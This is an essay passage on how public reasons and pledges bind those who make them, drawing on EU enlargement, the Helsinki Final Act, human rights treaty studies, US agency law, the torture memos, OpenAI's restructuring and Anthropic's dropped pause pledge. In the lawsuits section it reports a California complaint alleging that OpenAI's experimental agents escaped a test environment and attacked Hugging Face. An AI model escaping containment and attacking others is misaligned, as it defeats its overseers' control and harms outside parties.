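Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used much the same approach as Havel. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, avoided the subject of EU membership in a speech to the Ukrainian parliament, Zelenskyy said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether he saw no place for Ukraine in the EU, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* The question was a good way to press someone who wanted to avoid a yes or no. Zelenskyy also told the EU that Ukraine was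 fighting for its values, and within weeks EU leaders were saying the same.

Antoaneta Dimitrova, in Leuffen and colleagues, argues that fear of Russia, the obvious rival explanation, would not alone have produced an offer of membership. The United States, Britain and Canada helped Ukraine without one. Russia had also been a visible threat in the western Balkans for years, and the EU had not admitted those countries any faster. When Russia attacked Georgia in 2008, Georgia's leaders did not connect their defense to Europe's values so forcefully, and the EU did much less. That comparison is weaker than the others, because the 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a far larger war. Schimmelfennig agrees that entrapment played a part but thinks the principle itself had changed. He thinks the EU now rewards countries for resisting Russia and paid little attention in 2022 to how far the candidates had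 reformed.

Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger, in *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, tested for entrapment in the European Parliament by hand-coding more than 1,700 statements about enlargement from debates between 2019 and 2024. Members who already favored enlargement supported Ukraine more strongly after the invasion and extended the argument to Moldova and Georgia, then more weakly to the western Balkans. Skeptics did not become supporters. The radical right went quiet, and its Identity and Democracy group mentioned Ukraine only eight times after June 2022.

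Hunter and colleagues interpret silence as a way of escaping the trap, but Schimmelfennig also expects silence from people caught in it. The effect of silence depends on the setting. A government that says nothing at a summit where decisions need unanimity lets the decision pass, whereas a member of parliament who says nothing in a debate can still vote no and loses nothing by having avoided the subject.

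A leader who doesn't mind standing alone is harder to hold to declared principles. Hungary's Viktor Orbán threatened for weeks to veto the opening of EU membership negotiations with Ukraine. In December 2023, after the Commission released €10.2 billion that it had frozen over Hungary's breaches of the rule of law, he left the room so that the other leaders could decide without him. This was a bargain in Elster's sense, made without any appeal to principle.

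Sandra Lavenex, another participant in the debate, points to people whom the EU's principles plainly cover but who cannot make much use of them. European governments have committed in treaties, directives and their own constitutions to protect refugees, while working to stop non-European refugees from arriving to claim that protection. She calls this organized hypocrisy, a separation of what an institution professes from what it does. Schimmelfennig answers that the EU owes refugees protection under international law but promises membership only to European states. That explains the legal difference between their case and Ukraine's. It is probably as important that Ukraine's president could telephone Rutte, while refugees outside the border have no one to represent them at the summit.

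### Where the candidates stand

No country has joined the EU since Croatia in 2013, but several are now close. In June 2026, after the member states had agreed to start drafting Montenegro's accession treaty, the Commission adopted the budget arrangements for its entry (European Commission, *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession*, 2026). By the Commission's annual report in November, Montenegro had opened all 33 chapters of the negotiations and provisionally closed 21. It could finish negotiating in December and sign the treaty in June 2027, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). Albania hopes to finish by the end of 2027, Moldova by early 2028 and Ukraine by the end of 2028, though the Commission thinks Ukraine must reform faster to manage that.

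iDNES.cz's *Ukrajina musí zrychlit, jestli chce do EU* adds that Ukraine has opened four of the six groups of chapters and meets the conditions for the other two. Serbia made no substantive progress, though its voters replaced the ruling coalition in October. North Macedonia still has not adopted the constitutional amendments about its Bulgarian citizens to which it committed itself. The Commission describes Georgia, whose accession process has halted, as "a candidate country in name only", The Brussels Times reports.

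The order in which candidates are advancing toward EU membership is hard to explain by rhetoric alone. Montenegro, with about 600,000 people, is cheap to admit and had been negotiating for a decade before Zelenskyy made any of his speeches. Even so, it faces a list of demands from Croatia, most of them about the wars of the 1990s, as Cotidianul's *Raportul anual privind extinderea UE* reports. The Commission has also separated Moldova's progress from Ukraine's on the ground that accession depends on merit. Scicluna's *Framing wartime enlargement* similarly finds that EU leaders have talked about enlargement far more often since the invasion, but still mostly as a conditional process in which candidates have to earn each step. Zelenskyy's appeals helped Ukraine start the accession process, but EU leaders kept the right to decide how long it would take.

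### The Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet Union and its western rivals shared a set of declarations but, unlike the EU's governments, not a way of life. In August 1975 the leaders of thirty-five states, including nearly all of Europe, the United States and Canada, signed the Final Act of a conference on European security in Helsinki. The Final Act was a political commitment, not a legally binding treaty. The political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) tells its story in *The Helsinki Effect*.

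Soviet leaders had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, mainly so that the West would accept Europe's postwar frontiers, though they also hoped for trade and technology. The members of the European Community insisted on including human rights and freer contact between people, while the American government at first took little interest. Soviet leaders accepted those passages in exchange for the rest. The text also gave them some protection by ruling out interference in a state's internal affairs. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, some members of the Politburo were alarmed when they saw the full text, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

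The Helsinki Final Act required each signatory to publish the text, and *Pravda* printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others set up a group in Moscow to monitor Soviet compliance. They collected complaints from prisoners' families, religious believers and people the state would not let emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia the signatories of Charter 77 asked the state to respect the Final Act and two United Nations covenants that it had ratified.

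Volpin had quoted the Soviet constitution, which only Soviet officials were entitled to enforce, but Orlov could quote the Helsinki Final Act, which the American president had also signed. Like the Berlin Act in Morel's campaign, it let foreigners say that a state's treatment of the people it ruled was their business. In 1976 Congress created a commission to monitor compliance, partly because Representative Millicent Fenwick had met dissidents in Moscow the previous summer. Western delegates raised the cases of individual prisoners at the follow-up conferences in Belgrade and Madrid.

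None of this protected the people who did the quoting. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp and five in exile, and in 1982 the last three members of the Moscow group who were still free dissolved it.

Thomas nevertheless argues that the Final Act helped to end communist rule. He says it gave scattered critics a common program and moved human rights from the edge of western policy toward the center, so that the trade and respectability the Soviet government wanted came to depend on how it treated its citizens. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, by the historian Sarah Snyder (2011), supports much of this with a study of the network that linked the monitors to western officials and campaigners. Her strongest evidence comes from the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to hold a human rights conference in Moscow and western governments used their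 consent to press for the release of prisoners, more emigration and an end to the jamming of foreign radio.

Other historians give the Final Act a smaller role. Stephen Kotkin (2009), in *Uncivil Society*, argues that outside Poland there was hardly any organized opposition, and that communist establishments brought themselves down through debt and loss of confidence. Charter 77 fits his description, since it had fewer than 2,000 signatories after twelve years. Samuel Moyn (2010), in *The Last Utopia*, thinks human rights caught on in the later 1970s because people had lost faith in grander political hopes. If Moyn is right, the Final Act benefited from the change more than it caused it.

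Comparing Poland and Romania, which signed the Final Act on the same day, helps a little. In Poland, workers, intellectuals and a powerful Catholic Church had enough room to organize, and opposition groups used the Final Act along with many other arguments. In Romania, the writer Paul Goma wrote in support of Charter 77 in early 1977. The police had arrested him by April, and he was in exile before the end of the year. Nobody built a movement on the text after him. The evidence for Thomas's claim is therefore strongest on a limited point, that the Final Act gave outsiders grounds to be heard and made some later concessions easier to demand. The evidence is much weaker on whether communist governments would have survived without the Act.

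### Counting the effects of human rights treaties

Almost every state has ratified several human rights treaties, some earlier than others, so researchers can look for the effect of these promises worldwide. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway did so in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), using records on 166 countries over nearly forty years that covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in politics. For torture, she used the US State Department's annual reports to grade countries on a five-point scale.

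Oona Hathaway found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often had better records than those that had not. But once she controlled for factors such as war, wealth and type of government, ratification was frequently associated with worse ratings than expected. She found signs of an association with better ratings only in full democracies. She suggested that governments can win praise for signing treaties while hardly anyone checks what they do afterward, which may even relieve the pressure on them to change. This is the licensing effect that critics of Elster's argument would predict, occurring among states.

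In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared repression in about 150 states from 1976 to 1999 with how many of the main human rights treaties each state had ratified and how closely its citizens were tied to international nongovernmental organizations. They measured repression on a five-point scale covering killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. States that ratified more treaties were no less repressive, and sometimes more so, but those with stronger ties to these organizations were less repressive. They called this "the paradox of empty promises" because governments signed for show, yet the standards they endorsed gave campaigners something to use against them and others.

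Both studies measured outcomes on short scales, so they are better evidence of a difference's direction than of its size. The direction was surprising, and researchers have since found two reasons to doubt it.

Governments decide for themselves whether to ratify. A new democracy may sign the torture convention because it has inherited a brutal police force, and its record will look bad for years however hard it tries to reform. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships that allow several parties tend to torture more and to sign the convention more often. Comparing signatories with other states will therefore make the treaty appear to cause torture that was already happening.

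In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons (2009) tried to separate the effect of ratification from the reasons governments ratify. She modeled each government's decision to ratify, including factors that should not directly affect its conduct, such as its legal tradition and how many of its neighbors had signed. She also compared countries with their own earlier records, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Sweden and Sudan. With these adjustments, ratification was associated with modest improvements on several of the rights she studied, which included fair trials, religious freedom, freedom from torture and girls' education. The improvements were mostly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

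The other problem, Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), is that the monitors who write the reports have become stricter. They look harder, have more sources and count abuses they once ignored, so a government that behaves just as it did in 1980 gets a worse score thirty years later. Most ratifications came in the later years, so the stricter scores go disproportionately to states that have ratified.

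Better monitoring can make abuse appear to rise when it has fallen. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 cases of abuse a year, and monitors record 30% of them. One country then ratifies a treaty and cuts its abuses to 800, while the other does neither. Meanwhile, the monitors improve and begin to record 50%. Recorded cases in the ratifying country rise from 300 to 400.

| | Actual abuses, early | Recorded, early | Actual abuses, late | Recorded, late |
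|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that ratifies | 1,000 | 300 | 800 | 400 |
| Country that does not | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 |

If a researcher pools all the years, the treaty appears to make things worse by 33 cases, because 400 were recorded under it and the three figures recorded without it average about 367. If the researcher instead compares the two countries in the same late year, the treaty appears to help, with 400 cases recorded in the country that signed and 500 in the one that did not. But this comparison also fails if monitors pay special attention to countries that have signed. If they recorded 65% of abuses in the country that signed, they would find 520, and it would look worse than the country that had not.

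Fariss dealt with the problem by estimating how strict the yearly reports were at each point between 1949 and 2010. As a steadier yardstick, he used records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers can revise as new evidence appears. The corrected scores showed that respect for human rights had improved over recent decades, and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better treatment instead of worse. In a later article, he found the same for other human rights treaties.

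That correction is also open to question. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) argued that it gives far too much weight to mass killings, which are rare, and far too little to torture and political imprisonment. They replaced the data on torture and political imprisonment with random numbers and still got the same rising trend. When they weighted all the indicators more equally, the improvement disappeared. If they are right, Fariss has shown that there are fewer massacres, which matters a great deal but is little evidence of how police treat prisoners.

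The corrected association also doesn't prove that treaties cause improvement, because governments that are already improving may be more willing to sign. The early finding that treaties make things worse depends heavily on which states sign and how monitors measure abuse, so it is poor evidence that promises license abuse. The evidence that treaties do good on average across all countries is not much better.

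### Who is free to use the words

Eric Neumayer's statistical study *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) found that ratification rarely had an effect that held in all circumstances. Ratification was more likely to improve respect for human rights the more democratic the country was, or the more its citizens took part in international nongovernmental organizations. In harsh autocracies with little civil society, ratification had no effect or was sometimes associated with more abuse.

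Simmons explains the pattern by arguing that people decide whether to invoke a treaty based on what they could gain and how likely they are to gain it. With invented figures, citizens of a stable democracy might gain only 1, because they already have most of the rights in the treaty, with an 80% chance of success, for an expected gain of 0.8. Under a secure dictatorship they might gain 10, but with a 2% chance, which gives 0.2. In a country between the two, a gain of 6 and a 40% chance give 2.4. Simmons therefore expects a treaty to add little in established democracies, and here her theory differs from Neumayer's. Both expect a treaty to do least where nobody can safely quote it.

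The Helsinki case follows the same pattern, with Poland and Romania at different points on Simmons's scale. It also shows that foreign allies can only partly replace a free press or an independent court. They made Orlov famous, but he served all seven years in the camp, and the Soviet government released him from exile in Siberia only in 1986, when it wanted something from them.

The applicants in the EU's eastern enlargement were free to speak, as Soviet citizens were not, and they had allies inside the Community whom France could not arrest or ignore. This helps explain why France kept its word even though no domestic group forced it to, which makes the case look like an exception. North Macedonia had the same freedom and could quote much the same words, but its allies did not care enough to punish Greece, France or Bulgaria for a veto.

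## Written reasons and pledges, with and without an enforcer

Citizens of a dictatorship can quote a human rights treaty to no effect, because nobody has to answer them. Where courts are independent, a critic who quotes an official's own reason may persuade a judge to overturn the decision. But even strong courts cannot examine a reason that officials keep secret, or one that nobody has a legal right to challenge. The United States has examples with and without an enforcer. Federal agencies must explain themselves to judges, while an AI company that promised to pause its work if it became too dangerous later withdrew the promise.

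### Why a reason commits the person who gives it

The ward manager who announced a rule about Christmas also took a position on later holidays. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that almost any stated reason commits the person giving it, at least provisionally, to deciding the other cases it covers in the same way. That person can still make exceptions or change their mind, but then owes an explanation.

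Nobody can foresee every case that a reason will cover, so it is often prudent not to give one. Schauer thought this helps to explain why some powerful institutions prefer silence. American juries usually deliver a verdict without explaining it, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of appeals a year without comment.

### Agencies judged on the reasons they gave

Federal agencies must usually give reasons for their decisions, and courts hold them to those reasons. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute over a utility company that was reorganizing under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company's managers had bought shares during the reorganization, and the Commission refused to let them convert these into stock in the new company as other shareholders could, citing court rulings on the duties of trustees. The Supreme Court found that those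 rulings did not support the refusal. The Commission may have had better grounds, but it had not relied on them, and the Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave.

The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience and its governing statute, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The managers' earlier victory got them a better explanation of the decision but did not change the outcome.

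Courts also enforce something close to Elster's consistency constraint. Since a 2009 ruling on indecent language in broadcasting, an agency that reverses a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, and must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. The Interior Department broke this rule over a road that an isolated Alaskan town wanted through the Izembek wildlife refuge. One secretary refused permission in 2013, finding that the road would harm wildlife. In 2018 another agreed to a land exchange that would allow the road, but he did not address the earlier findings, and a federal judge canceled the exchange the next year. The government dropped its appeal, but by then a third secretary had quietly signed a second exchange, with reasons for departing from those findings. The department announced another exchange in October 2025.

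Sometimes an agency does change course after a court rejects its reasons. In 1981 the Transportation Department scrapped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, arguing that manufacturers would install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The insurance company State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court pointed out that detachable belts were no argument against requiring airbags. The department brought the requirement back in 1984, but it would lapse if enough states passed seat belt laws. Too few did in time, and carmakers had to comply. The department had a new secretary by 1984, so the ruling may not have been the only cause of the reversal, but she could no longer use the old reason.

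Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990), a study of federal appeals court rulings, found that agencies made major changes in their position in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to them. In the rest, critics could expect a delay, a small adjustment or a better defense of the policy they opposed. The study is old, and it could not count the decisions that agencies softened or abandoned because they expected to have to defend them.

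Wiseman and Wright (2020) credit the courts with more influence. They argue that judges regularly rule against agencies and block policy changes, even when the agencies are doing what Congress and the president want. Their conclusion is compatible with the 40% figure, because an agency that could eventually produce a better reason may run out of time, for example if an election brings in officials who no longer want the policy. Much of what critics win is therefore delay, which would be worth less if agencies could have AI systems draft new reasons overnight.

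### The census question

The outcome of the best-known recent case depended on timing. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts expected about 6.5 million people to go uncounted because many immigrants would refuse to take part, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. That could have cost Democrats seats in Congress and changed where hundreds of billions of dollars of federal money went.

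States, cities and immigrant groups sued. Evidence from the lawsuits showed that Ross had wanted the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. Mother Jones (2019) reported that John Gore, the Justice Department official who drafted the request, agreed with an opposing lawyer that the question was "not necessary" for enforcing the Act. The Census Bureau's top scientist had warned that the government already had more accurate citizenship data in its records.

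In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine justices ruled against Ross. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). He also wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" or judicial review would be "an empty ritual" (quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). A different majority held that an official could reasonably have decided to ask the citizenship question, so Ross's reason would have been good enough if he had meant it.

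Justice Samuel Alito objected that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his "real reasons". His position partly resembles the view that people subject to a decision mainly need a reason they can examine, whatever the official's motive. That view works less well here, because Ross's reason depended on the Justice Department's needs, which outsiders could hardly assess without the internal record. An official who wanted to avoid losing in court as Ross did might decide to put less in writing.

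The Court sent the matter back without forbidding the question, so Ross could have tried again with a different reason. But the Census Bureau had said that, without extraordinary resources, it needed to settle the form by June 30, three days after the ruling. The law professor Justin Levitt doubted that Ross had time to come up with "a real reason", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case*. The government announced on July 2 that it would print the forms without the question. President Trump insisted on finding another way to include it, but gave up on July 11 and ordered agencies to compile citizenship data from existing records.

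The government had to drop the citizenship question after the Court found its stated reason contrived, but largely because the deadline for printing the census forms left no time to try again. If the same ruling had come a year earlier, Ross might have been able to keep the question just by writing a better memo.

### The torture memos

In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote another set of reasons that no judge or voter could read. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows, and officials treat its opinions as binding. The CIA had captured a man known as Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader, and wanted to question him using methods that might violate the federal law against torture.

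On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo that his deputy John Yoo had largely written. It defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. It added that the law might not bind interrogators acting under the president's authority as commander in chief, and that they might be able to plead necessity or self-defense. In a second memo that day, Bybee approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. CIA interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

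Bybee's reasons were general, as Schauer would expect, but because they were secret, their generality only extended the permission to more cases. The Pentagon reused the August memo's reasoning in a 2003 report on its own interrogation rules, according to a Washington Post article that Margolis (2010) cites. Yoo wrote another memo for the Defense Department in March 2003, and the blog emptywheel (2010) argues that the CIA then used it to justify its treatment of several detainees. The people who might have turned the reasoning against its authors did not know it existed, so it was extended only to cases that interrogators or their superiors wanted it to cover.

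The memos also gave the interrogators who relied on them something close to immunity from punishment. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the office's legal advice.

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in October 2003, concluded that the opinions were badly reasoned, and that December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's March memo. The August memo stayed in force until June 2004, when the press obtained it. About two weeks later, officials said they would replace it. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, told journalists, "We're scrubbing the whole thing", according to a draft ethics report by the U.S. Department of Justice.

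The replacement, which the department published at the end of December, began by calling torture abhorrent. Its author, Daniel Levin, dropped the comparison with organ failure and the argument about the president's powers. He said in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. In May 2005 the office secretly approved the CIA's techniques again, including waterboarding, singly and in combination.

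The leak therefore greatly changed the government's public reasoning but left the permissions in place. The CIA's last known use of waterboarding was in March 2003, more than a year before the leak. Outside authorities imposed the firmer limits. Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in December 2005, the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to them, and President Obama restricted all interrogators to the Army's manual in January 2009. The leak may have helped bring about these changes, but so did the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, published six weeks earlier.

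Yoo and Bybee faced few consequences for the memos. The Justice Department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct. Margolis, a senior career official, rejected this finding and found only "poor judgment", as Truthout's *The Torture Memo John Yoo Should Have Written* recounts. The Senate had confirmed Bybee as a federal appeals judge in March 2003, before the public knew about the memos.

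His lawyers, Mahoney and Johnson, argued in *Classified Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility* that he had answered unsettled questions in good faith during a national crisis, and that many high-level officials had reviewed the memos and agreed with them. That may be a fair account of his motives. But those officials mostly served the same president and shared the same fear of another attack, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the reasons would have persuaded someone who might have suffered as a result.

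### OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI's founders made a promise that officials could enforce. They set up the company in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The mission helped them attract donations and researchers. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case everyone.

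OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. In late 2024 it announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with its owners' profits. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a wealthy charity that owned shares in it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, were already investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets, and in May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

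Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and stressed its commitment to its founding principles. The company owed its legal form to those principles, so it could hardly have told the official who enforced them that they were out of date.

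In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit's board alone appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. A committee of the nonprofit, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or control, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

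Compared with the 2024 plan, the concession is large, at least on paper. Delaware attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who had an interest in claiming the credit. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk and opposition from former employees at the time, so it is hard to say how much the attorneys general achieved by themselves. The first commitment in California's memorandum, that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, has no connection to humanity's benefit.

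Critics find the result much less impressive than the original promise. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because nobody had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The old structure also capped what investors could earn and gave the nonprofit everything above the cap. The nonprofit gave up that right for a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. This was a huge sum for a charity, but a poor exchange if OpenAI one day earns the vast profits that the cap was meant for.

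A year later the campaign site OpenAI Report Card judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement required two who did not, and OpenAI reached that number in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The campaigners behind the site opposed the deal, but these facts are easy to check. Their complaint that OpenAI has failed to staff the safety committee properly is harder to tie to the agreement, because the memorandum has no specific term on the committee's staff, though it lets the nonprofit claim reasonable help from the company's employees.

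The strength of the arrangement depends on whether people who sit on both boards are willing to overrule themselves. The nonprofit's board can even give up the special shares that let it keep control. If it did, California would be entitled to be notified, and would have to find grounds for a lawsuit.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a court to enforce the original promise. He accused its leaders of stealing a charity and sought up to $150 billion, the removal of chief executive Sam Altman, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims after less than two hours because he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.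 The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), and the judge adopted their verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk owned a rival AI company, and in 2018 he had proposed a for-profit OpenAI under his control, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Bolingbroke also had his own reasons for quoting the Whigs' principles at them, but his motives did not make the Whigs any more consistent. Musk's motive likewise has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke its promise, though it may have made jurors less sympathetic. The jurors decided the case on timing, so no court has yet ruled on the promise itself.

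California returned to court on November 16, 2026, over a different set of statements. That July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from those practices.

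OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and cooperated with the state, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims. If they are accurate, the 2025 agreement has not kept the state well informed, even though it obliges OpenAI's senior managers to be available every quarter to the office that now accuses the company of stonewalling.

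### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had no attorney general to enforce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities in its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In a description quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

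The pledge had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. But announcing added safeguards was much easier than announcing a pause, and Anthropic never announced one under the pledge.

On February 24, 2026, the company released a third version of the policy without the commitment. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. In its announcement, the company described the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports,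 with outside review.

The argument against pausing alone is serious, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. The 2024 version of the policy already addressed the problem by letting the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. Anthropic therefore turned an exception into the general rule. Every developer can also give this new reason. If each will pause only when the others do, none will pause first, and each can describe its position as responsible.

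In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

The direct harm to Anthropic seems to have been mostly this loss of trust. The policy was voluntary, so customers and investors had no claim against the company, and it revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Rivals that make sincere pledges will now also find it harder to convince anyone, as will campaigners who ask governments to rely on companies' promises. In terms of the consistency constraint, Anthropic adopted a broad principle when a test of it looked distant, and breaking it turned out to do the company little harm.

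California has since created a partial enforcer. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine a company that does not. But a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A fine therefore protects the public only against a company that breaks its framework without first amending it.

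### Which reasons changed decisions

| Record | Were the reasons public? | Who could enforce them? | Effect on decisions | Effect on later reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Yes | Courts | Major changes in about 40% of the cases sent back | Often a better defense of the same policy |
| Census question | The stated reason was, the motive was not | The Supreme Court, just before a printing deadline | No citizenship question in 2020 | Ross had no time for a new one |
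| Torture memos | Not until 2004 | Nobody outside the executive branch | Little direct effect from the leak | A milder public memo, then secret approvals |
| OpenAI's purpose | Yes | Two attorneys general | Nonprofit kept formal control | Continued appeals to the mission |
| Anthropic's pledge | Yes | Nobody | Some added safeguards, no announced pause | Promises to report in place of a promise to pause |

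Publicity alone mostly led people to revise what they had written. Anthropic's promise was public throughout, and the reasoning in Bybee's memo became public in 2004. In both cases the authors faced harsh criticism and replaced the text, but kept most of their freedom to act. OpenAI's promise was no more public than Anthropic's, but two officials could sue over it, and the company dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control.

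An enforcer was not always enough either. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost in the Supreme Court and still got its way, and the Interior Department got its way for a while over the Alaskan road, because each could give a new reason and had time to do so. Ross could also have given a new reason, but he had no time. OpenAI had time, but it could not change its founding purpose without review by the attorneys general, so it had to bargain with them.

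Other differences between the cases could also explain the results. OpenAI was preparing to raise enormous sums and needed to avoid a long fight over who owned it, whereas the CIA believed that lives depended on its interrogations. A company with as much to lose as Anthropic had from pausing might have resisted the attorneys general much longer than OpenAI did. OpenAI's concession left it free to keep building and selling its models, and nobody has yet tested the committee's power to stop a release against the company's wishes.

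## What people say in open and closed meetings

A court may reject an agency's reason long after the agency gave it, but Elster expected an audience to affect people earlier, while they are still arguing about what to do. Testing this requires records of people deciding things in private and of similar people deciding similar things in front of an audience. Such records are rare because people who meet in private seldom want a transcript. Elster began with two eighteenth-century assemblies whose debates are unusually well documented.

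### Philadelphia behind closed doors, Paris before a crowd

The Federal Convention met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787, and its members kept the proceedings secret. Madison later said that if they had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt that consistency required them to keep their positions. In secret, nobody felt bound to an opinion he no longer believed. The delegates could also sit as a "Committee of the Whole" to take preliminary votes that were not binding. Madison saw the consistency constraint as a nuisance, since it can discourage an honest man from admitting that he was wrong.

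The French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91 had roughly 1,200 members, compared with 55 at the Philadelphia Convention, and it met in front of spectators who constantly interrupted. It first planned to meet in full session two days a week and work in committees the rest of the time. Jean-Joseph Mounier, who led the moderates, liked committees because they protected members from their own vanity and from fear of disapproval. Bouche, a more radical deputy, complained that committees sapped revolutionary fervor. Full sessions soon replaced the committees. The Assembly also adopted roll-call votes, and lists of the members who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris.

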